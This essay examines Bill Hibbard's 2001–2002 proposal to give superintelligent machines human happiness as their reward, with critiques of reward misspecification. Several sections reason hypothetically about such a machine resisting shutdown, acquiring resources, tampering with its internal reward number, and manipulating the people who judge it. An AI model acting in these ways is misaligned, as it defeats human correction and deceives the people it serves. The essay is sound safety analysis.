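# Bill Hibbard's proposal to reward superintelligent machines for human happiness

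## Learning from reward, and the setting in 2001

Bill Hibbard, a visualization scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2001 that machines far more intelligent than people should take their reward from human happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into much more powerful ones, which would use it to learn how to behave. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) described the outcome as "unconditional love for all humans" and offered it in place of rules of conduct such as the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

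Hibbard's proposal combines reinforcement learning with a classifier, and much of the later argument is about what happens when a classifier supplies a powerful learner's reward.

### Rewards, discounting and delay

Reinforcement learning means learning which actions to take from the rewards and punishments that follow them. The learner, usually called an agent, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, then repeats the process in a new situation. Nobody tells it which action was right. A simple agent estimates how much reward tends to follow each action in each situation, and moves that estimate a little toward each new result. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another in case the estimate is wrong.

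Take a household robot with two possible actions, playing a song and washing the dishes. Its owner carries a button that sends it points. A song pleases the owner at once and earns 1 point. The owner doesn't notice clean dishes until it is time to cook, two steps later, and then they earn 2 points. Which action is better depends on how much a later point counts against an immediate one. The usual way to settle this is a discount factor, a number g between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to increase the discounted sum

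$$r_0 + g\,r_1 + g^2\,r_2 + g^3\,r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ the next one, and so on. Treat the song and the dishes as one-off choices with no other points at stake. At g = 0.9 the song is worth 1 and the dishes are worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the robot washes up. At g = 0.5 the dishes are worth only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the robot plays the song. The switch comes at a g of about 0.71. Discounting also keeps the arithmetic finite. For an agent that runs indefinitely, a plain total of future rewards can grow without limit, which leaves no way to compare two plans, whereas 1 point at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − g), or 10 when g is 0.9.

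The sum contains only points. Songs, dishes and the owner's pleasure enter it through the button and in no other way.

Hibbard's terms differ slightly from the textbook ones. He wrote of "values" that reinforce behavior, such as eating, reproduction and avoiding pain in animals, and said that in humans these values are called emotions. So when he proposed giving machines emotions, he meant, at least primarily, giving them a source of reward. A hard-wired value is a source of reward that the builders fix at the start and the machine does not relearn.

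Suppose that between washing the dishes and receiving the 2 points, the robot also opened a window and moved a chair. One evening's experience isn't enough to determine which of the three actions earned the points. This is the temporal credit assignment problem, the task of working out which of several earlier behaviors deserves credit for a reward that arrives significantly later. In his 2002 conference paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard called it the main difficulty in building a reinforcement learner.

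Trial and error will eventually sort out the window and the chair, because on some evenings the robot will wash up and leave the chair alone. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each optional action, so ten such actions during the delay make 1,024. A better method is to learn predictions. Once the robot has learned that a clean kitchen usually comes before points, it can treat the clean kitchen as a reward and credit the washing immediately. Hibbard noted that neuroscientists had found a reward-predicting mechanism in animal brains, but one that works when the delay is short and predictable. The problem is much harder with human happiness, since what a machine does today may make somebody happy or miserable years later. Hibbard wanted machines to balance immediate gratification against long-term happiness roughly as people do for themselves, but he gave no discount factor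 or other formula for doing so. He proposed to solve the credit problem by having machines simulate events internally, which became part of the design.

### Classifiers, and the cases nobody labelled

An owner can reward one robot by pressing a button, but a machine that deals with billions of people needs an automatic way to tell whether they are happy. For this, Hibbard proposed what is now called a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories.

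People collect photographs of faces and label each one "happy" or "unhappy". The program starts with arbitrary internal settings and predicts the label for a photograph. A training procedure compares the prediction with the actual label and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the collection, the predictions mostly match the labels. In this method, called supervised learning, every example comes with its right answer, whereas a reinforcement learner receives only a score for what it did.

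To check the result, developers hold back some of the photographs, say 1,000, and count how many the finished program labels correctly. If it gets 970 right, they can expect about 97% accuracy on new photographs from the same source, but they can't conclude much about other kinds of photographs. Suppose every picture in the collection shows an adult posing in a studio, and the happy people are all smiling while the others are not. Two different rules then fit every label, "this person is happy" and "the corners of this mouth turn up". The rules give different answers for a polite smile at a funeral or a bride in tears, but the collection has no such pictures, so which rule the program learns depends on details of the training method. Adding pictures on which the rules give different answers would help, if somebody thinks of collecting them, but adding another million studio portraits would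 not.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard and several mailing lists, called this gap between training examples and later cases a general problem of supervised learning as people practise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had criticized Hibbard's proposal in a draft book chapter. The problem gets harder when a classifier supplies the reward. A program that only sorts photographs receives whatever people send it, while a reinforcement learner encounters situations that its own actions bring about. Its training pushes it toward situations that score high, whether or not anyone foresaw them when labelling the examples.

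### A graphics programmer and two famous warnings

Hibbard's background was in weather visualization. According to ACM SIGGRAPH's *William (Bill) L. Hibbard*, a collection of conference biographies, he took degrees in mathematics and computer science and joined the university's Space Science and Engineering Center (SSEC) in 1978. He was the main author of Vis5D, a program that turns the output of weather models into three-dimensional animations that users can rotate and explore. In *The Top Five Problems that Motivated My Work*, Hibbard (2004) wrote that it was probably the first open-source visualization system. Weather services and research centers in several countries adopted it. He finished his doctorate in 1995, with a dissertation on visualization.

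Hibbard had some experience with machine learning. In his early years at the center he wrote, for fun, a program that played the board game Othello and learned the weights it used to score positions. He recalled in *My Career at SSEC* (2006) that nobody there could beat it. He had also been thinking about what very intelligent machines would do to humanity since he took an artificial intelligence course in 1969.

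The occasion for writing about it came in July 2000 at SIGGRAPH, the large annual computer graphics conference, which McGuire covered from New Orleans in *A Game Developer's Review of SIGGRAPH 2000*. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave a keynote on machine intelligence that was so popular that the organizers invited him to continue the next day. The Los Angeles Times had already covered the subject in 1999, in *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* The article described Kurzweil and like-minded researchers who expected people to migrate into machines and typically held that nobody could prevent super-intelligent machines even if we wanted to.

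Kurzweil expected intelligent machines in about 30 years, around 2030. Hibbard admired his record of predictions but thought him too optimistic, and guessed "within about 100 years". Hibbard argued from neuroscience that injuries, brain scans and electrical stimulation all tie mental behavior to particular brain functions. He concluded that minds have physical explanations and that people will eventually learn to build them, but this reasoning doesn't indicate how long that will take. On what would happen in the next 30 years, he only referred readers to the modest expectations in his 1999 list of open visualization problems.

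Hibbard wrote in the 2002 paper that humans can know about 200 other people well, while machines running on Internet servers would come to know billions. He considered that number the true measure of their intelligence relative to ours. He also thought it was the source of the danger, because a machine that could follow the dealings of billions of people at once could manipulate society in ways no human would understand.

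The other famous warning of that year came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. As Hibbard summarized the article, Joy wanted to ban intelligent machines, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all of them can copy themselves and so escape human control, but he was pessimistic about banning the machines. Hibbard shared this pessimism because he thought voters in democracies would not turn down wealth without work. He thought they would accept regulation, though, as they accept safety rules that make cars and household chemicals serve them better. This political judgment explains much of the proposal's form, since regulators would need to know what to require of a machine. Hibbard's answer was that it must love all humans.

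### The four texts of 2001 and 2002

Hibbard set out the proposal four times within two years. The column came out in *Computer Graphics* in February 2001 (volume 35, number 1, pages 11 to 13). In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his running list of writings and talks, Hibbard calls it his first publication about intelligent machines and says it defines his basic position. In November 2001, the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan printed a Japanese translation of Hibbard (2001).

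The column summarizes a book that Hibbard was already writing in public. He posted the draft on his university web page under the Wagnerian title *Götterdämmerung*, with the subtitle "Dawn of the Human-made Gods" (Hibbard, 2001). The version there is dated 7 April 2001, two months after the column, but the column gives the draft's web address, so an earlier version must have been online by then.

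In 2002 Hibbard published the four-page *Emotions Versus Laws* in the proceedings of the 6th World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics, according to the publication list of the SSEC Machine Intelligence Project. It is unclear whether referees read it. The finished book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, appeared the same year from the academic publisher Kluwer Academic/Plenum. McCarty (2002) forwarded the publisher's description to an academic mailing list that October, in *new Kluwer books*. The book kept the draft's three main parts, whose titles are also the column's headings: humans will create such machines, the machines must love all humans, and should humans become such machines? It has 20 chapters, up from 16 in the draft, with new ones on the state of the art, "brain engineering" and existing public policy for information technology.

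Yudkowsky later told Hibbard that he had singled him out for criticism because the passage he quoted had appeared in "a peer-reviewed AI journal". Yudkowsky was mistaken about the field and almost certainly about the peer review. The passage came from a piece in *Computer Graphics*, which Hibbard described as the quarterly newsletter of SIGGRAPH. The piece ran in VisFiles, a visualization column that Hibbard had taken over in 1999. He wrote about one installment a year, solicited the rest from other researchers, and valued the column as "a great opportunity to get things off your chest". When he gave up the column, Hibbard thanked three people for editorial support and his guests for their contributions in *Goodbye* (2003), but mentioned no referees.

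The mistake doesn't affect whether Yudkowsky's criticism was right, but it does affect how much precision to expect from the passage, which Hibbard wrote for graphics programmers in a piece of about 2,500 words. Yudkowsky explained that he had wanted a journal citation because people don't expect emails written in thirty minutes to meet the standard of a submitted paper. By that reasoning, the column should be held to a standard somewhere between the two. Hibbard did stand behind the column, though, and linked to it from the book's web page as a summary of the book.

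## The design Hibbard published in 2001 and 2002

Hibbard described almost the whole design in one paragraph of the column. In the 2002 paper he also explained how the machines would plan and who should teach them, and he dropped a few smaller ideas.

### Recognize, hard-wire, predict

Hibbard's design starts with simple machines that learn to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. In the paper he added "other human behaviors" to that list. These machines are classifiers and don't act on anybody. He thought building them "should not be difficult", a forecast that later work on emotion recognition has tested.

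Engineers then hard-wire what the simple machines have learned into much more complex ones. A complex machine receives positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy. Hibbard compared this to innate human emotions, such as the one for warmth. A baby is born finding warmth pleasant but has to learn how to get warm. Similarly, the machine starts out with human happiness as its reward but has to learn what makes people happy.

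In *Re: New Singularity-relevant book*, a message to the superintelligence mailing list SL4, Hibbard (2002) said he took his use of "emotion" to mean a source of reward from the biologists Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman. Both held that emotions are essential to intelligence because they reinforce or select intelligent behavior.

Negative reinforcement discourages harm, and positive reinforcement pushes the machine to improve people's lives. When a critic complained that the proposal was only a defense against fears of AI, Hibbard (2002) answered in *Re: FAI and SSSM* that reinforcement is "a two-way street" and that his book describes the "heaven on earth" such machines would create.

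The complex machines also have to predict future human happiness. In the column, Hibbard pointed out that investors already used learning machines to predict the prices of securities. Intelligent machines could likewise learn algorithms for predicting happiness, and engineers could "use those predictions as emotional values". He didn't explain there how a machine would predict something so complicated.

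Hibbard expanded on this in the 2002 paper by proposing that consciousness is a simulator, which lets a brain process experiences that aren't happening. A chess player can imagine, in a few seconds, a sequence of moves that loses the queen, although those moves might take an hour in a real game. Because the imagined delay is short and predictable, the brain's reward-predicting mechanism can attribute the loss to the right move, and the player learns from it without actually losing the queen. A machine with a good enough simulation model could learn in the same way from a decision that will make somebody miserable ten years later.

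On SL4, Hibbard added that every known effective solution to the temporal credit assignment problem requires a simulation model of the world. The simulator he had in mind would consist of billions of interacting threads and cover all of humanity, unlike the weather models whose output he had spent his career displaying.

In the column, Hibbard also suggested that machines could learn to predict measures of quality of life, such as health and wealth, and take these as reward too. He gave no reason, but a plausible one is that health and wealth don't depend on how a person looks or sounds. A man with untreated high blood pressure, for example, can still look and sound cheerful. Hibbard left these measures out of the 2002 paper, where he argued that people are the best judges of their own interests. But they appear on his talk slide *What is This Thing Called Love?*, so it isn't clear that he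 had given them up.

### A reconstruction in symbols

Hibbard gave no formula in either text. What follows is a reconstruction, and the symbols are not his.

Let $o_{i,t}$ be what the machine sees and hears of person $i$ at time $t$, and let $R$ be the hard-wired recognizer. It turns each observation into a score, positive for a happy person and negative for an unhappy one:

$$h_{i,t} = R(o_{i,t})$$

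Some rule $F$ combines the scores of all $N$ people into the reward, and the machine chooses the actions that it expects to produce the largest discounted sum:

$$r_t = F(h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t}), \qquad \text{maximize}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + g\,r_1 + g^2\,r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $g$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the probability-weighted average over the outcomes the machine considers possible. The builders fix $R$, $F$ and $g$, and the machine learns everything else, including its simulation model and its estimates of what each action leads to. Its understanding of people can therefore keep improving while $R$ stays as the builders set it. Neither text contains a procedure for correcting $R$ later.

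To include the other two sources of reward in the column, replace each $h_{i,t}$ inside $F$ with

$$u_{i,t} = h_{i,t} + a\,\hat{h}_{i,t} + b\,\hat{q}_{i,t}$$

where $\hat{h}_{i,t}$ is the machine's prediction at time $t$ of the person's future happiness, $\hat{q}_{i,t}$ is its prediction of their quality of life, and $a$ and $b$ are weights that Hibbard never gave.

The term with $a$ causes trouble if we take the column literally. Suppose $a$ is 1, there is no discounting, and a machine correctly predicts on each of five days that a woman will enjoy a party on the sixth. The machine receives the value of her enjoyment six times, once for each prediction and once when she enjoys the party. An equally good party that the machine arranges on the spot brings that reward only once, so the machine has a reason to prefer pleasures it can predict well in advance. Worse, the machine learns its own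 predictor, so this part of its reward isn't hard-wired. If the predictor is too optimistic, the machine is rewarded for happiness that doesn't occur.

There is a way to use predictions without this distortion. Let $P_t$ be the machine's prediction, at time $t$, of all the discounted happiness still to come. Instead of paying for the prediction itself, pay for the change in it, $g\,P_{t+1} - P_t$. Over a long run the discounted sum of these payments is

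$$(g\,P_1 - P_0) + g\,(g\,P_2 - P_1) + g^2\,(g\,P_3 - P_2) + \dots = -P_0$$

because every later term cancels, provided the predictions stay within some limit. $P_0$ is the prediction from before the machine did anything, so the total is the same whatever it goes on to do. The machine still gets a prompt signal when its prospects improve, which speeds up learning, but the signal doesn't change which plan is best.

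The 2002 paper is closer to this. In it, Hibbard wrote that the emotions "will be used with a simulator", and he no longer described the predictions as values in themselves. He may have seen the problem, or he may just have phrased the idea differently.

### A lonely man and his neighbor

Hibbard expected intelligent machines to be in constant contact with everyone through everyday objects. Suppose a widower lives alone, and the machine talks to him through a speaker in his kitchen and watches him through a camera. His voice is flat and he sits slumped over his breakfast, so the recognizer scores his happiness at −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

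The machine uses its simulation model to try out two plans, chatting with him every week itself or introducing him to a neighbor who also plays chess. Hibbard had such introductions in mind. A machine that knows everybody intimately puts any two people one step apart, and he suggested that it could find people their optimal mates.

In an example with made-up numbers, each time step is one week, $g$ is 0.9, the horizon is twelve weeks, and $F$ adds up the scores.

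| Plan | Change in the widower's score | Change in the neighbor's score | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly chat with the machine | +0.6 in all twelve weeks | none | 4.31 |
| Introduction to the neighbor | −0.1 in week one (he is nervous), 0 in week two, +0.7 in the other ten | +0.3 in the last ten weeks | 5.18 |

If the machine counted only the widower's happiness, the introduction would score 3.59 and the machine would chat instead. Including the neighbor's gain makes the introduction the better choice. A machine that looked only one week ahead would miss this, because the introduction starts with a loss.

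The machine makes the introduction. Over the next weeks, the recognizer scores both men's faces and voices, and the machine receives those scores as reward. If the widower's score rises by 0.2 instead of the expected 0.7, the machine corrects its simulation model, lowers its estimate of how much introductions help men like him, and may suggest a choir next time.

Suppose the widower finds the neighbor tedious but smiles at him every Thursday out of politeness. If the recognizer scores these smiles as happiness, the machine counts its plan as a success and does the same for other lonely people. If the builders included a prediction of his health, it might eventually reveal the mistake. Otherwise nothing in the loop could correct it, because every correction the machine makes is toward the recognizer's score.

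### The love of a mother

Hibbard's main constraint concerns $F$. He warned against rewarding machines for average human happiness, since this could reinforce behavior that causes the deaths of unhappy people. He proposed modeling the reward on a mother's love for her children, saying that she values each child and puts her energy where it is needed.

In the column, Hibbard objected to reducing a machine's values to "a single number such as maximizing average human happiness", but it is hard to say exactly what this rules out. If he objected to any single number, his view conflicts with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is one number. Even a machine that keeps a separate score for each person must somehow rank two plans to choose between them. He more likely objected to the average. If so, the mother model amounts to two requirements on $F$: it must count everyone's score,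 and it must direct more of the machine's effort to people in need.

"Where it is needed" is also ambiguous. It could mean the people who are worst off or the people whom help would benefit most. A child with a fever needs help in both senses, but the two meanings differ when the choice is between a patient whose pain no treatment relieves and a widower who would cheer up after one phone call. A mother might well sit up all night with the patient even though it changes nothing, but a machine that maximizes scores would phone the widower, unless $F$ gave an enormous weight to the slightest relief of severe pain. Hibbard returned to the question of how to add up the scores in later papers.

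To value each person, the machine would also have to know each person. James Rogers, a participant on SL4, doubted that a machine with limited resources could do this for billions of people. He expected it to represent most of them as small deviations from a typical human. Hibbard replied that people average in this way because their brains are physically limited, and that machines without those limits would have detailed models of everyone. His reply assumes that the hardware will be large enough. If Rogers was right, the machine's predictions would be worst for the people who differ most from the typical human, and it would be most likely to misjudge what they need.

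Hibbard also called the love "unconditional". He didn't define the word, but in the formula it would naturally mean that a person's weight in $F$ doesn't depend on what they do, whether they pay for the service or which country they live in. He expected companies to want machines that maximize profits and governments to want machines effective in war, and he considered both aims incompatible with love for all humans.

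### Wanting company

People who love someone usually want to be with them. Hibbard thought it could be dangerous to build this desire into a machine, because people sometimes want to be alone. He suggested that machines might instead be rewarded when people want their company. A machine with this reward would try to be attractive company but wouldn't force itself on anyone.

The suggestion deals with the intrusive machine, but the widower's case shows a drawback. If the machine gets a small bonus for every week in which he wants its company, and he loses interest in it once he has a friend, then a bonus above about 0.12 a week makes the weekly chat more rewarding for the machine than introducing the two men. The machine therefore doesn't introduce them. Nothing has been forced on the widower, and he is better off than he was before, but the two men together are worse off than they would have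 been with each other's company.

Hibbard had this worry, or at least a related one. In the April 2001 draft of the book, he included a section titled "Increasing Human Dependence" in the chapter "Good God, Bad God", alongside sections on privacy and mental illness. The company reward doesn't appear in the 2002 paper. Only the harmless half remains on the slide *What is This Thing Called Love?*, which says that the machines should leave us alone when we want.

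### No interests of its own

The reward contains no term for the machine's own interests, such as survival, growth or comfort. Hibbard wrote that machines must have "no ego", and that giving them any values in their own interests would be very dangerous. He argued that people won't be able to follow such a machine's thoughts, so they couldn't sort out the effects of a conflict between its interests and theirs. Kluwer advertised Hibbard's book with the same idea, saying that self-interest reinforces human learning but selfless and compassionate values must drive machine learning.

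A year later Hibbard qualified the ban. He now thought that machines would inevitably derive some values in their own interests from the desire to serve people better. His example was a machine that learns to make its simulations more accurate, because better simulations help it predict and achieve human happiness. He considered these derived interests safe because they are subordinate to human interests.

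Under this formula, a machine that expects to raise future scores has a derived reason to stay on, since it can't make anyone happier once it is switched off, and to acquire more computers and cameras. These interests are subordinate to the sum of discounted scores, and therefore to human interests only to the extent that the scores track human interests. The safety of the derived values thus depends on $R$ and $F$ being right. If people wanted to switch the machine off because $R$ was wrong, the machine would have a derived interest in preventing them, unless their unhappiness about its resistance outweighed everything else in the sum.

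### Teachers of good will

The machines would not know at first how to balance one person's happiness against another's. Hibbard expected people to teach at least the first machines. The reward would make them good students, since they would want to please their teachers. In his account, students learn facts, but they also acquire new emotions derived from their innate ones and learn how to balance them. The teachers should therefore be "sane people with good will toward other humans".

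After the builders have finished, moral judgment enters the design only through the teachers, and it acts through the same reward as everything else. Early on, the teachers may be nearly the only people the machine observes, so their expressions would determine most of its score. A teacher who looked pleased when the machine lied to a stranger would be training it to lie. Later, the machine deals with millions of people, and the teachers' approval becomes a tiny part of the total. Their lessons would then last only if following them still raised the score. Hibbard required good teachers but described no way to select them or to check what the machine had learned from them.

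### The happiness of machines, and human minds inside them

Hibbard thought people would owe something to the minds they create. He cited Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and abandons it to misery. Hibbard argued that we can't let machines pursue their own happiness, because they might achieve it at our expense, so we must accept responsibility for their happiness. He hoped this would be easy, because the Dalai Lama teaches that compassion for others and lack of ego lead to happiness, and a machine built with these traits might be happy by nature.

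Hibbard applied the same values to people who move into machines. *Current Connections between Brains and Machines* (Hibbard, 2002), a chapter of the book, began with the claim that human minds will eventually be able to migrate into artificial brains. But humans are selfish, and a selfish human with a vastly enlarged mind would have everyone else at its mercy. In the column, Hibbard proposed that the new brains should have hard-wired love for all humans, both those who migrate and those who stay in their bodies. People who migrated would bring their selfish emotions with them and gradually unlearn them under "constant and irresistible negative reinforcement". He thought people would accept this condition in exchange for an indefinite life span and greater intelligence.

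Here the hard-wired values have to overcome existing ones, which a newly built machine does not have. The same difficulty made Hibbard wary of genetic engineering. He expected it to be much easier to breed more intelligent humans than to replace their self-interest with concern for everybody else's happiness.

### What a builder would still have to decide

Anyone who tried to build the machine from the column and the paper would soon have to make choices that Hibbard hadn't made. Besides the discount factor and the rule for combining people's scores, at least four were open:

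- The learning algorithm. Hibbard required reinforcement learning with a simulation model but named no method that would work for billions of people and delays of years. A builder would also have to decide how much the machine may experiment on real people while its simulations are still poor.

- The training data. Somebody has to label the faces and voices, and the column and paper don't specify who. If the people in the recordings report how they felt, the recognizer learns to estimate a feeling. If onlookers do the labelling, it learns what looks like happiness to onlookers. The texts also don't specify which countries, ages or situations the examples should come from.

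- The scale of happiness. A recognizer that only sorts people into happy and unhappy gives the same reward for mild contentment as for ecstasy, so the machine has no reason to do more for anyone who has crossed the line. With a graded scale it always has a reason to do more. A builder might be tempted to use the classifier's confidence as the grade, but confidence measures how clear-cut the case is, and a broad grin can be a clearer case than deep satisfaction. Scores also have to mean the same thing for different people, or the machine will favor those with expressive faces.

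- Who counts as human. Hibbard included minds that have migrated into machines, which have no natural face or body to read. He didn't discuss fetuses or patients in a coma. Someone whom paralysis has left without facial expression is obviously human, but a recognizer trained on faces might return a neutral score for them whatever the machine does, and it would then learn nothing about how to help them.

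## Why Hibbard thought the design solved the problem of machine goals

Hibbard deliberately left the learning algorithm open. In his 2006 exchange with Yudkowsky, he explained that he had picked reinforcement learning partly because it defines a problem that many different algorithms might solve, and nobody yet knew which ones brains use. He meant his argument for safety to hold for all algorithms that solve the problem.

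Hibbard argued roughly as follows. Rules can't control a very intelligent machine. The machine's behavior comes from whatever rewards its learning, so people should control the reward. The right reward is human happiness, because people know best what is good for them. A capable learner will look far ahead, so it won't settle for short-term pleasures, and it will develop only interests of its own that help it serve people. The public must then make sure the law requires machines to be designed this way.

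### The trouble with laws

Asimov introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in a 1942 story. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a person or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people unless an order would cause such harm, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

In the column, Hibbard objected that any set of laws is ambiguous, so somebody has to judge how it applies. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". His 2002 paper presents this as a dilemma. If the machine judges its own cases, the laws are no safeguard, because its own interpretation settles every case. If people judge, they will be overwhelmed, because the cases will involve problems that only a much more intelligent mind can follow.

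Hibbard (2014) gave examples of how laws for robots can fail in his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He recalled Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, where a criminal can divide a crime into tasks for several robots so that none of them recognizes its part in the crime. He also described how laws can conflict, using the example of a robot police officer who sees a hitman aim at a victim and must either harm the hitman or let the victim come to harm.

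Hibbard resolved the conflict by giving each outcome a number and having the robot weight each number by the outcome's probability. He valued the victim's safety four times as highly as the hitman's. With his made-up probabilities, shooting scores 0.764 and holding fire scores 0.36, so the robot shoots.

The method gives an answer in every case, which Asimov's laws do not. But somebody had to decide that the victim counts four times as much as the hitman. If both men count equally and the probabilities stay the same, shooting scores 0.55 and holding fire scores 0.60, so the robot lets the hitman fire. This is awkward for a proposal based on unconditional love, which most naturally means that people count equally whatever they do. A fuller calculation would include the victim's family and everybody who doesn't want to live among hitmen, and might well reverse the result again. Either way,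 the builders still have to make a judgment in advance when they choose the numbers.

The recognizer has to determine what counts as "happy", much as a court has to interpret "harm". A machine that searches for situations the recognizer scores too highly is doing something very similar to what Hibbard's lawyer does.

A machine whose goal is people's happiness has no reason to evade a rule against hurting them, unlike a lawyer who looks for loopholes because the client wants something the law forbids. This advantage would be hard to get from any list of prohibitions, and it is the best thing about Hibbard's idea. But it holds only if the machine aims at people's happiness rather than at a score that usually goes with it.

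Hibbard also compared laws to expert systems, programs that engineers build from fixed rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". These programs do badly on cases that no rule covers, and Hibbard thought a legal code for machines would fail for the same reason. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, he added an example from language. Linguists had spent generations writing rules, but programs that learned statistically from large amounts of text worked better. He concluded that people can't write down accurate rules for their values either. Language models have since made this example much stronger.

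I think the analogy with expert systems proves less than Hibbard wanted.

An expert system's rules have to supply all of its competence, whereas a prohibition only has to exclude a few things. A device can limit a truck's speed without being able to drive. The failure of expert systems is therefore a good reason not to rely on rules alone, but a weak reason to give a learning machine no rules.

### Reward as the point of control

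The AI researcher Ben Goertzel posted four ideas from Hibbard's book to SL4 in October 2002. Rogers objected to the claim that programmers cannot program intelligent behavior, saying that they obviously can. Hibbard conceded that "cannot" may have been too absolute, but maintained that in practice machines will have to learn such behavior.

In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard described how the learning might be organized, dividing an artificial brain into interacting processes, each with its own reward. Some processes learn to predict what the machine will sense next and are rewarded for accuracy. Others learn to act in the world and are rewarded only for human happiness. He thought this reward could be enough even for learning language, because a machine rewarded for pleasing its teachers has an incentive to learn to talk to them.

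In this view, whoever sets the reward for a machine's outward actions determines its behavior. So Hibbard wrote in May 2003 that safety should be ensured through the machine's values. He wanted the machine to have good teachers, but otherwise required only that its learning and reasoning be accurate. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, whose guidelines he took to require control over the machine's thoughts.

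There are good reasons to accept the premise, but one of Hibbard's own examples counts against the strong version. He described evolution as a case of reinforcement learning, in which survival and reproduction reinforce genetic mutations. Yet evolution produced people who pursue sex and sweet food, which used to go along with survival and reproduction. Few of them try to have as many descendants as possible, and many used contraception when it became available. A machine that learns from human happiness could likewise end up pursuing its teachers' praise. Hibbard could answer that the machine never stops learning, so the reward will keep correcting it. That answer works for small mistakes, but not if the machine has learned to avoid correction.

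A machine could also increase its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess robot that keeps its number of wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can increase the number without playing. He thought builders could avoid this by defining the goal as something that happens in the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* likewise sets aside agents that only maximize reward, because they may take control of its source, and instead considers machines that value states of affairs, citing Hibbard's 2012 work for this alternative. In his 2001 and 2002 design, however, the reward is the recognizer's output, a number inside the machine. Hibbard gave no reason why a machine able to alter its own hardware would not change that number.

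### The best judges of their own interests

Hibbard chose happiness as the reward on the democratic principle that people can be trusted to judge their own interests. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he considered and rejected a complex formula for human well-being. He argued that letting people express their own well-being through their happiness shows more respect for their freedom.

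This argument has some merit. If experts wrote a formula that gave points for savings, exercise and marriage, a machine rewarded by it would have a reason to push a contented bachelor into marrying. With Hibbard's reward, the machine would have that reason only if marriage would make him happier. Hibbard's reward also takes into account small children, who can't vote but can express happiness.

But a vote is a deliberate choice, unlike most facial expressions. A woman training as a surgeon might be tired and anxious for years, yet say when asked that she would choose the same career again. The recognizer would go by her tired face instead of her answer, which is what a democracy would use. Trusting people's judgment seems to require asking for it, at least some of the time.

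Hibbard's own remarks also make it doubtful that people are the best judges. In 2005 he said that some people chase pleasure without becoming happy, partly because they have inaccurate models of what makes them happy in the long run. If he was right, people may be good judges of how they feel but poor judges of how to become happier. His design fits this view, since people judge the results and the machine chooses the means, but citizens of a democracy also expect a say in the means.

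The larger problem is that the people judging the machine might not be independent of it. Voters can remove a government, and in a healthy democracy the government can't rewrite their opinions. Hibbard's machine would understand billions of people and could, by his own account, manipulate society in ways they would never understand. It could then get better verdicts by keeping its judges in permanent artificial pleasure or making them easier to satisfy. The comparison with democracy doesn't answer this problem, because democracy itself depends on limiting this kind of influence.

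### Consciousness as a simulator

Hibbard's theory of consciousness made him confident that the machine would look past immediate gratification. He set out the theory most fully on a conference poster, *Why Are We Conscious?* (Hibbard, 2002), which starts from experiments on how animals learn about delayed rewards.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, and two seconds later it gets a sip of juice. At first, certain cells in its midbrain release a burst of the chemical dopamine when the juice arrives. After enough repetitions, the burst comes at the light, and the juice no longer produces one. If the juice then fails to arrive, the cells fire less than usual at the moment when it was due. This looks like an error signal for a prediction:

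$$\text{error} = \text{reward now} + g \times \text{new prediction} - \text{old prediction}$$

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the discount factor g is 1, because two seconds hardly matter. An untrained monkey predicts nothing, so the error is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice. Once the monkey has learned, the light raises its prediction from 0 to 1, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The error at the juice is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, or 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if the juice doesn't come. Dopamine strengthens connections between brain cells, so the monkey's response to the light gets credit before the juice arrives. The monkey can also learn a sequence of actions from last to first, with the prediction for each action serving as the reward for the one before it.

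Hibbard relied on a 1999 paper by Joshua Brown, Daniel Bullock and Stephen Grossberg to explain how a brain might do this. They modeled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. *Modeling dopaminergic and other processes involved in learning from reward prediction error* describes their model as two pathways that meet at the dopamine cells, whose firing depends on the balance between them. One pathway excites the cells in response to rewards and the cues that precede them. The other inhibits the cells when a reward is due, so it has to learn when the reward will come. This works for a regular delay of two seconds, but not for a reward that arrives at some unknown time in the next ten years.

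Hibbard thought that evolution got around this limit with consciousness, the simulator that replaces a long delay with a short imagined one. He cited the researcher Roland Suri, who had found indirect evidence that dopamine plays a part in learning from an internal model. Suri also suggested that the model runs on a compressed time scale.

In Hibbard's theory, the simulator attaches to the senses while we perceive and detaches while we dream, remember or imagine. He noted that imagining an event activates the same cells in the cortex as experiencing it. He also cited evidence that conscious attention goes to whatever contradicts our predictions, which is where we have something to learn, and that familiar skills often need no attention. In 2004 he compared his view with that of Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who thought consciousness gives the brain's planning functions a summary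 of the state of the world.

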